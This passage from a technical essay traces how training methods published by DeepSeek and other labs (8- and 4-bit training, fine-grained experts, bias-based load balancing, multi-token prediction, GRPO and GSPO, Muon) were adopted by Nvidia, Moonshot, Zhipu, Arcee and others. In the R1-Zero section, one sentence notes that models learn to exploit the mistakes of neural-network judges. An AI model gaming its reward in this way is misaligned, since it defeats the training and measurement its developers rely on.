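The V3 report ends its engineering section with a list of requests to chip makers. DeepSeek wanted Tensor Cores that add FP8 products more precisely and apply the group scales themselves, so that partial sums don't have to be moved to the CUDA cores. It wanted chips to convert numbers to FP8 while loading them from memory, because the H800 has to read 16-bit activations, convert them, write them back and read them again. DeepSeek also asked for a separate processor to handle communication, which occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800.

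Chip design could be an effective way for a follower's knowledge to reach the leaders, because any company that buys an improved chip benefits without reading the report. But DeepSeek's most important request was for microscaling, and the V3 report mentions that Nvidia had already announced support for it in its next generation of chips, Blackwell. DeepSeek therefore can't have caused that feature. At most, it is plausible that DeepSeek's other requests influenced later designs.

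### 8-bit training after V3

Nvidia didn't switch to DeepSeek's method immediately. *Nemotron-H* (2025), published four months after the V3 report, describes a 56-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained in FP8 the older way. Nvidia used one scale per tensor and E5M2 for gradients, and kept the first four and last four layers in BF16.

Nvidia's next step was MXFP8, the 8-bit microscaling format that Blackwell supports. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.5% of BF16. They used 8-bit numbers for the weight multiplications in every transformer block. Like DeepSeek, they found that E4M3 works for gradients once the groups are small, and their model did substantially worse with E5M2.

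They may have got this from DeepSeek, since they cite V3 as related work, but it looks more likely that they discovered it independently. The format itself comes from the Open Compute Project, and they mistakenly list V3 among earlier systems that used E5M2 for gradients, an error they would hardly have made if they had copied DeepSeek's choice.

DeepSeek's influence on Nvidia is much clearer, because Nvidia documented it. In August 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) described a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had pretrained in FP8 on 20 trillion tokens. A month later, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) set out that method in detail and credited DeepSeek's report. The method uses 128 × 128 blocks for weights, 1 × 128 tiles for activations and gradients, and E4M3 for all of them. Nvidia's main change was to keep the first block of layers and the last two in BF16.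 Nvidia, one of the best-resourced companies in the industry, had replaced its own recipe with a follower's within eight months of the DeepSeek report's publication.

Meta's Llama 4 also used FP8, as Mishra and colleagues note. Whether DeepSeek's example had anything to do with that is a guess.

### From 8 bits to 4

On Blackwell chips, 4-bit multiplication is two to three times as fast as 8-bit. But the 4-bit format can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore uses a separate E4M3 scale for every 16 numbers, plus an FP32 scale for the whole tensor. The industry's standard 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses groups of 32 and only powers of two as scales, so a scale can be nearly twice as large as it needs to be. In Nvidia's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more training tokens with MXFP4 to match NVFP4.

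Even with the better format, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends four precautions:

- About 15% of the network, mostly at the end, stays in higher precision.
- Before some multiplications, a Hadamard transform spreads outliers over their neighbours. In a group of four, it turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. Applying it to both inputs leaves the result of the multiplication unchanged.
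- Gradients use stochastic rounding. A value of 2.4 becomes 3 with a probability of 40% and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out to zero.
- Weights share scales in 16 × 16 blocks, which keeps the stored weights identical in the forward and backward passes.

Nvidia describes the square blocks as similar to DeepSeek's, which documents a modest influence. It cites other researchers or its own experiments for the other three precautions.

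Nvidia tested the whole 4-bit recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and comparing it with the same model trained using the DeepSeek-style FP8 method. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, while the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The gap was larger on coding, where the 4-bit model scored 56.7 and the FP8 model 59.5, though Nvidia suspects this was due to noise in the tests.

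Nvidia then pretrained a larger model, the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. By the end, 7% of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero, a sign of underflow. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and the number fell back to normal when Nvidia switched formats.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as V3. To estimate how much 4-bit training hurt the model, Nvidia branched off short BF16 runs at three points and found that the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% worse on average. The main run diverged at one stage, but switching to BF16 didn't fix it, so the 4-bit numbers probably weren't the cause.

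The recipe is still changing. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Nvidia and an Austrian institute, compared variants on runs of up to a trillion tokens. The best variant finished 0.8% behind BF16 on a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and 1.2% behind on an 8-billion-parameter dense model. The smaller model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a developer has to pay for long tests to improve on the published recipe. The best variant also drops the square weight blocks, the one feature that Nvidia had likened to DeepSeek's.

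DeepSeek has been more cautious with 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company introduced them during post-training, for the experts' weights and part of the attention indexer. On current chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit ones. DeepSeek points out that future hardware could make this mixed multiplication a third more efficient, which is in effect another public request to chip designers.

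## What other methods did the open labs put into circulation?

Latent attention and 8-bit training mainly make a model cheaper. Follower labs have also published methods that change how a model learns, including a finer division of the model into experts, an extra prediction task, a reinforcement learning algorithm and a new rule for updating the weights. Meta published a detailed account of what breaks during a very large training run, which labs share less often than new methods.

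### Smaller experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small component called the gate scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Because only those experts run, the model can store much more in its parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991, and Google researchers made it work in large language models. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) added layers of up to thousands of experts to a recurrent network, the kind of model that preceded the transformer. A model with 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, had 24% lower perplexity than models that did the same amount of arithmetic. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee et al., 2020) brought experts to the transformer, in a translation model with 600 billion parameters that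 sent each token to at most two experts.

DeepSeek used many more experts and made each one smaller. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each has to handle many unrelated kinds of text. Splitting each of 16 experts into four and activating eight instead of two keeps the amount of computation the same but raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4.4 billion. The team also set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same things. They credit an earlier paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues with the prototype of the shared expert.

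DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model matched its own 7-billion-parameter dense model, trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, with about 40% of the computation. That is a compute multiplier of 2.5, but much of the gain comes from using experts at all, a method Google had already published. A test on a smaller model gives a better idea of what DeepSeek added, because it compared the new design with a GShard-style model that also used experts. The new design matched that model even though the GShard-style model had 1.5 times as many expert parameters and did 1.5 times as much computation.

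In V3, 58 of the 61 layers have experts. Each of those layers has one shared expert and 256 others, eight of which process any given token. The experts in each layer are spread over eight servers, and V3 sends each token to at most four of those servers to reduce network traffic. This limit rules out many of the roughly 400 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 256.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

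The gate tends to keep selecting the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that an expert that gets more tokens early on trains faster, so the gate selects it even more. The rarely selected experts learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle.

Google's remedy was an auxiliary loss, a second term in the training objective that penalises uneven use. A common form is

balance loss = α Σ_i f_i P_i

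where f_i measures how many tokens go to expert i, P_i is the gate's average score for that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The drawback is that the gate now has two goals. A strong penalty makes it send tokens to experts that are less busy but also less suitable, while a weak one leaves the load uneven. Lepikhin and colleagues also capped the number of tokens per expert. If both of a token's experts were full, the token skipped the layer.

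Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, control the load without touching the objective. Each expert gets a bias, b_i, which starts at zero. The gate selects the experts with the highest values of

s_i + b_i

where s_i is the expert's score for the current token. After each training step, the software counts the tokens that each expert received and adjusts the bias:

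b_i ← b_i + 0.001 if expert i had fewer tokens than average
b_i ← b_i − 0.001 if expert i had more tokens than average

Suppose a token scores 0.700 for a busy expert and 0.690 for an idle one. Each step lowers the busy expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the idle one's by 0.001, so the gap of 0.010 shrinks by 0.002. After six steps, the token goes to the idle expert. The bias affects only which expert is chosen, and the layer still uses the original scores to weight the experts' outputs when it combines them.

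On a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more than its fair share of tokens with the auxiliary loss and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. DeepSeek later repeated the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

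A test in the same report makes the bias look less important. The usual auxiliary loss pushes the model to use all the experts evenly within each training text, even one about chemistry. The bias balances their use only over a whole batch, which leaves some experts free to specialise in chemistry. When DeepSeek changed the auxiliary loss to cover a whole batch too, it did as well as the bias. In the billion-parameter test, the model's loss was 2.258 with balance per text and 2.253 with either of the batch-wide methods. The improvement thus seems to come from balancing over more tokens, and a rival that already did that would have had little to gain from switching to the bias. V3 still uses a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

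Wang and colleagues also explain why they rejected an older method called expert choice, in which each expert picks its own tokens. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert picks a given token depends on later tokens, so the assignment leaks information about the text the model is supposed to predict. They calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, the leak could exceed 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

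### Predicting more than one token

Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict only the next token. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues at Meta proposed training it to predict several. They gave a model four output heads on top of a shared network. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. The training loss is the sum of the four heads' errors. They acknowledge that others, including Qi and colleagues in 2020, had already studied multi-token prediction, and suggest that researchers had overlooked it because it helps only in large models.

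Their own results fit that explanation. They trained models of six sizes on code, removing a layer from the main network for each head they added so that the totals stayed equal. The smallest models got worse, while the largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, another programming test. But for ordinary text, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens did no better than the baseline on six standard language tests, and one that predicted four did slightly worse.

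DeepSeek adopted the idea for V3 but changed the design. Meta's heads work in parallel, so the second head has to predict its token without knowing what the first one will be. DeepSeek's extra module works in sequence. It takes the main network's vector for the current position, h_i, and the embedding of the actual next token, and combines them:

h′_i = M [h_i ; Emb(t_(i+1))]

M is a learned matrix, and the semicolon joins the two normalised vectors end to end. One more transformer block takes the result and predicts token i + 2. DeepSeek notes that EAGLE, an earlier system for speeding up generation, kept a similar chain of predictions. V3 predicts one extra token this way. DeepSeek weighted the error on that token at 0.3 times the main error for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 times after that.

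In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, the extra task raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.3 to 74.0. The MMLU score fell by about a point. In *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) object that DeepSeek's comparison ignores the extra training time. This is fair, but the added time is probably only a few percent of the total, since V3's module adds one block to the model's 61 and a second pass through the output layer.

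A company can throw the extra module away after training or use it to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, the module predicts the tokens that come after the next one. The main model checks all the predictions in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The output stays as good as before, and the check takes little extra time because the chip has spare computing capacity during generation.

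The speed depends on how often the main model accepts the guesses. V3 accepts the second token 85% to 90% of the time, so each pass yields 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average. DeepSeek reports a speed-up of 1.8 times, close to that limit. On code, Meta's four-token model accepted an average of 2.5 of its 3 guesses, for 3.5 tokens per pass. It ran three times as fast. For a company that serves a popular model, the speed-up may matter more than the gain in test scores.

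### Reinforcement learning without a value model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to teach a model to reason in its most famous paper, published a year later. GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017.

Both algorithms compare the reward for each attempt with the expected reward, so they reinforce a correct answer more strongly when the question is hard. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. This network is usually about as large as the main one, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the reward from half-finished answers, and the actual reward arrives only at the end.

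GRPO has the model answer each question several times and uses the group's average as the expected reward. If answer i gets reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation. The advantages are

(1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1,  (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1,  −1,  +1

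Training makes every token of the first and last answers more likely and every token of the other two less likely. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all four had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

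The software usually collects a large batch of answers and then updates the model several times, so by the later updates the model has changed since it wrote them. GRPO corrects for this, as PPO does, with a ratio for each token:

w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

It multiplies the advantage by w, but limits (or "clips") the effect of changes in w. With a limit of 0.2, a token in a good answer gets no further push once it has become 1.2 times as likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

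In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 64 answers per question. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose moderately, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by applying GRPO directly to V3's pretrained weights. Companies normally train a model on human-written solutions before they start reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. It used fixed rules to assign rewards. A mathematics answer had to match the known solution, a program had to pass its tests, and the reasoning had to appear between set markers. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges because models learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

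DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem repeatedly and DeepSeek took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being given examples of either.

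R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When training R1, the released model, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a second round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. These stages raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, from 24.7 to 87.6. They hardly changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, so nearly all of R1's performance in mathematics came from the simple recipe used for R1-Zero.

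The result depends on a strong starting model. DeepSeek writes that V3's pretraining data contained many worked solutions in math and code, so the model could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The data also included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. R1-Zero may therefore have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models.

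### Qwen's revision

Alibaba's Qwen team found that training large models with GRPO could collapse irreversibly. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse to the ratio w. Such a ratio corrects for outdated data when averaged over many samples. GRPO has only one sample for each position in each answer, so the ratio mostly adds noise, which builds up in long answers.

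Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts that process a given answer change after a single update, so a token's probability can jump for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. Qwen had been working around this by recording which experts the old model used and making the new one use them again, which used extra memory and network traffic.

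Their replacement, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the old model)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an answer had three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9, GRPO would use those three numbers, while GSPO would use the cube root of their product, 1.03, for all three. In a real answer with thousands of tokens, the average stays much closer to 1. Qwen accordingly limits it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004 and discards whole answers that fall on the wrong side.

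On a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO trained stably without the workaround and learned faster than GRPO did with it. Qwen then used GSPO for the Qwen3 models. GSPO learned more than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, which left it less data to learn from. The team takes this as a sign that GRPO's token-by-token signal was noisy.

The method seems to work, but Qwen's explanation may be wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment on a Qwen model of the same size that removed the ratio and kept only the clipping of whole answers. The learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped. If that result holds, the benefit comes from the clipping, and the ratio is unnecessary. DeepSeek's experience with clipping is hard to compare with Qwen's. DeepSeek set the limit to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement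 learning, because a low limit discarded the signal from too many tokens and hurt the model. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit, which keeps it from distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, long the standard choice. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published openly in late 2024, computes the update for each weight matrix as a whole.

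Any matrix can be split into a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

G = U S Vᵀ

Here G is the gradient (smoothed over recent steps), the columns of U and V are the directions, and S contains the strengths. In practice a few directions tend to be much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly moves the weights along those few. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1:

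update = U Vᵀ

Orthogonalising an update turns a gradient with strengths of 10 and 0.1 into an update with strengths of 1 and 1. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that this changes the geometry of the update as well as its size.

Splitting a large matrix exactly would take too long at every step. Jordan's version first shrinks G until no strength is above 1, then applies the same formula five times:

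X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This needs only matrix multiplications, which chips do very quickly. It changes only the strengths, not the directions. A strength that starts at 0.1, for instance, goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. The result is only roughly 1, but that turns out to be good enough.

Explanations of why this helps are still partly theoretical. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that has to learn both common and rare facts. Ordinary gradient descent learns the common facts first and the rare ones very slowly, while Muon makes similar progress on all of them. This is a plausible explanation for larger models too, since much of what a language model has to know is rare in its training text.

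Jordan tested Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, and it improved the record by a factor of 1.35. It was unclear whether this would carry over to large models. Moonshot took up that question in early 2025 and made two changes, which *MuonAll* (2025), a study of fine-tuning with Muon, also describes. The first was weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights from growing too large. The second was to adjust the size of the update to the shape of the matrix. When all the strengths are 1, the typical entry of an update with A rows and B columns is

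1 / √(the larger of A and B)

so large matrices would get smaller changes per weight than small ones. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 times that square root, which makes the typical change 0.2 everywhere, about the same as with AdamW. A company can then keep the learning rates it has already tuned.

Moonshot reported that the Muon optimizer needed only about 52% of the training compute to reach the same loss as AdamW. Moonshot also released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens, along with checkpoints from the middle of training. When used to fine-tune an existing public model, Muon did only as well as AdamW.

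Later tests support Muon, but not necessarily the full saving. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimisers on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW didn't. Larger batches let a company spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, so this could matter most to developers with the biggest clusters. But each of these runs took about 5 × 10²² operations, 1.5% of what V3 used.

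The extra arithmetic is small in principle, and Jordan estimated it at 0.5% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a related optimiser, points out that the overhead is higher in practice because Moonshot's software repeats some of the work on many chips.

### Kimi K2's clipping fix

When Moonshot scaled Muon up further, the attention scores in a test model with 53 billion parameters grew past 1,000. Scores that large can make the softmax put all its weight on one token and destabilise training. A common solution is to normalise the queries and keys, but that didn't suit Kimi K2 because Moonshot had adopted DeepSeek's latent attention, which avoids rebuilding the keys during text generation.

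Moonshot's solution, which it calls QK-Clip, works on the weights. After each update, the software checks the largest score in each head, S_max. If it is above 100, the software multiplies the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys by

√(100 / S_max)

If the largest attention score is 400, Moonshot halves the query and key matrices, which lowers the score to 100. All the heads share the small key that encodes position, so Moonshot leaves that key unchanged and shrinks only the matching part of the query. Moonshot calls Muon with this addition MuonClip.

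Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens and reported no loss spikes. The clipping was needed mainly early in the run, and then the scores came down on their own. K2 shows that Muon can train a very large model stably. But there was no matching AdamW run at this size, so the claimed saving of nearly half still rests on much smaller experiments.

### Meta's record of a large training run

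*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report, is unusual for its account of operating 16,384 chips as one machine. It contains few new algorithms, and Meta chose a plain dense transformer partly to keep training stable.

During a 54-day period, the training run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance and changes to settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU problems alone caused 58.7%. Even so, the system spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

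These figures imply that a single chip would interrupt training only about once in six years, but a cluster of 2,048 chips, the size of DeepSeek's, would have about one interruption a day. Automatic recovery is convenient at that size and essential at Meta's. A smaller lab couldn't have collected this knowledge, and it is therefore most useful to the companies with the largest clusters, which include the leaders.

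The report also includes details that an outsider would be unlikely to ask about. Training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds. When all the chips paused at once, for example to save a checkpoint, the data centre's power use could swing by tens of megawatts.

Meta also explained how it chose the model's size. The method follows DeepMind's published work on scaling laws. Meta trained many small models, with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. For each budget, it found the best balance between a larger model and more training text, then fitted a curve:

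best number of tokens ≈ 0.29 × (training compute)^0.53

For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, this pointed to about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. A slightly smaller or larger model does almost as well near the optimum, so Meta could settle on 405 billion parameters.

A company can't tell from a low prediction error how well a model will do on a particular test, so Meta forecast test scores in two steps. It predicted how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers, then converted that into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models and the older Llama 2 family. For ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low, even though the final run was nearly 4,000 times as large as the biggest trial run.

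Other researchers have reused these details. *Dion*, for instance, uses Llama's batch size of 16 million tokens and its division of work among chips to estimate how much computing Muon would require at that scale.

### How the ideas travelled

None of these methods came from one organisation alone. DeepSeek adopted mixture-of-experts and load balancing from Google, and multi-token prediction from Meta. Reinforcement learning passed from OpenAI to DeepSeek and then to Qwen. Muon began with a small group of researchers, and Moonshot combined it with DeepSeek's attention. Meta's scaling method built on DeepMind's.

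Because the leaders published much of the groundwork, they could have made the same improvements themselves. They could still gain from the followers' papers, which add the last step in each line of work, such as finer-grained experts or an optimiser that works on a trillion-parameter model, and evidence from expensive training runs. The papers can't show whether Google or OpenAI had already taken those last steps in private.

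## Which labs have taken up these methods, and how fast?

A developer that releases a model's weights also releases a configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to rebuild the network. These include the number of layers, attention heads and experts, and the size of the compressed vector if the model uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). Outsiders can therefore see which published designs the developer uses, even if it never mentions them. An optimiser such as Muon affects only training, so outsiders learn about it only if the developer reports it.

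### What the released models use

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* summarises each model's design on a card. Of the 101 models it covered in September 2026, 65 used grouped-query attention (GQA) or a close relative, 24 used MLA, and 6 used DeepSeek Sparse Attention. All six models with sparse attention also used MLA.

These figures count cards rather than model families or companies, so six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 count as six uses of GQA, and Moonshot alone accounts for six of the MLA cards. The 24 MLA cards come from nine developers, of which six are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu AI, Ant Group, Tencent and Meituan) and the others are Mistral in France, Sarvam in India and Motif in South Korea. MLA has spread to at least eight companies besides DeepSeek, and sparse attention to two, Zhipu and Tencent. The gallery is one researcher's selection and covers only models with released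 weights, so it leaves out Claude and the main GPT and Gemini models.

None of the MLA models in the gallery is from an American developer. The GQA row includes models from Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and xAI's Grok. But this is weaker evidence of American reluctance to use MLA than it seems, because MLA is mostly found in very large models. At least twelve of the 24 MLA models have more than 600 billion parameters. The GQA row is much longer but has few models that large besides Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling appears to be the only American model of that size in the gallery, so American companies have had few chances to use MLA in the open models where it would help most.

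### How long adoption took

DeepSeek published MLA in May 2024 and released an experimental model with sparse attention in September 2025. The table shows how long these methods and Moonshot's version of Muon took to appear in large models from other developers. The dates for GLM-5, Ling 2.5 and Sarvam 105B come from *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

| Method | Published | Adopted in | Date | Delay |
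|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | May 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 14 months |
| MLA | May 2024 | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 19 months |
| MLA | May 2024 | GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 21 months |
| MLA | May 2024 | Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | February 2026 | 21 months |
| MLA | May 2024 | Sarvam 105B | March 2026 | 22 months |
| Muon, adapted for large models | early 2025 | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | August 2025 | about 6 months |
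| Sparse attention | September 2025 | GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 5 months |

The delays for MLA are upper limits, since a company may have used it in a smaller model first. For example, Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash, which isn't in the gallery, already had MLA when the company was developing GLM-5.

Much of the difference comes from when a method enters training. Developers normally choose the form of attention before pretraining, so adopting MLA has to wait for the next big run. But they can add sparse attention to a nearly finished model. According to Zhipu's report *GLM-5* (2026), the company first trained the indexer alone on about 2.8 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 20 billion. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the second step, 47 times as many. Zhipu fine-tuned versions with and without sparse attention on the same data and found that they tied. Results on long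 texts were mixed, with scores rising from 79.7 to 86.0 on one reading test and falling from 66.3 to 63.0 on another.

The five-month figure also makes sparse attention look quicker to adopt than it is. DeepSeek's version works on top of MLA, so Zhipu could add it quickly only because it had already adapted MLA.

MLA's early delays may also have arisen because labs took the method from DeepSeek's V3 rather than from V2, which introduced it. The V3 report in December 2024 showed MLA working in a much larger and more successful model. Raschka describes Kimi K2 as a scaled-up version of V3's architecture and writes that Mistral adopted the same architecture for Mistral Large 3. Counted from V3, the delays fall to 7 months for Kimi K2 and 12 months for Mistral Large 3, not much longer than it takes to plan, train and test a large model.

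Mistral's case also shows why configuration files are useful. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes the model as "trained from scratch" and mentions neither DeepSeek nor MLA. That description can be true of a model with a borrowed design, because training from scratch means that Mistral produced its own weights. But the announcement gives no hint of where the design came from, so the link would have been hard to find if Mistral had kept the weights and configuration file private.

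### Zhipu's changes to MLA

Zhipu ran the direct comparison of MLA and GQA that DeepSeek had never published. In models trained with Muon, MLA did worse than a version of GQA with eight key-value heads, whose cache was 3.6 times as large as MLA's.

| Design | Reading (RACE) | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
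| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| MLA with Muon Split and fewer, larger heads | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

Zhipu traced the problem to the way Muon treats MLA's up-projection matrices. Each matrix holds the weights for all the heads, and Muon orthogonalised it as a single block. Zhipu's fix, Muon Split, cuts the matrix into one piece per head and orthogonalises each separately, so the heads can change at different rates. This closed more than half of the original three-point gap with GQA. MLA's average over the four tests is still a point or more lower, so Zhipu's conclusion that MLA now matches GQA is slightly generous.

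Muon Split also kept the attention scores stable throughout pretraining, so Zhipu didn't need the clipping that Moonshot had invented for Kimi K2.

The last row of the table shows a change made for different hardware. MLA's extra arithmetic during generation grows with the number of heads. Zhipu points out that DeepSeek chose V3's number of heads to suit the H800 chip, and that this number is wrong for other chips. Zhipu therefore cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduces the arithmetic during generation without increasing the arithmetic during training. This mattered to Zhipu because it adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend.

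Zhipu also revised multi-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3's module learns to predict only one extra token, so its guesses get worse if the serving software uses it to predict several. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with three prediction steps that share one set of parameters, so the module takes no more memory than DeepSeek's. On Zhipu's private prompts, with four guessing steps, GLM-5's main model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

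### Arcee's Trinity

The American startup Arcee AI released Trinity Large in January 2026, with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about its sources. The expert layers follow DeepSeek's design, with larger experts to speed up the model. The rules that split text before it becomes tokens come partly from DeepSeek's V3. Arcee trained the model with Muon, but kept GQA.

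Choosing GQA made Muon easier to use. The team knew from Moonshot's work that attention scores can grow dangerously large under Muon. Because GQA stores complete keys, the team could use the common remedy of normalising the queries and keys, which didn't suit Kimi K2.

They also replaced DeepSeek's rule for balancing the experts, which moves a bias by the same amount whether the expert is slightly or severely underused. Early Trinity runs were unstable, and the team suspected that the biases kept jumping back and forth around their ideal values without ever settling. Their new rule makes the step depend on the size of the imbalance:

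v = (average load − expert's load) / average load
step = 0.0005 × tanh(2v)

The tanh function's output is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. An expert with no tokens gets a step of 0.00048, while an expert that is 1% short gets 0.00001. The software also averages each step with earlier ones to smooth out noise. Trinity Large finished training on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The team also took other measures against instability, so the smooth run can't show how much the new rule contributed.

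### Thinking Machines' Inkling

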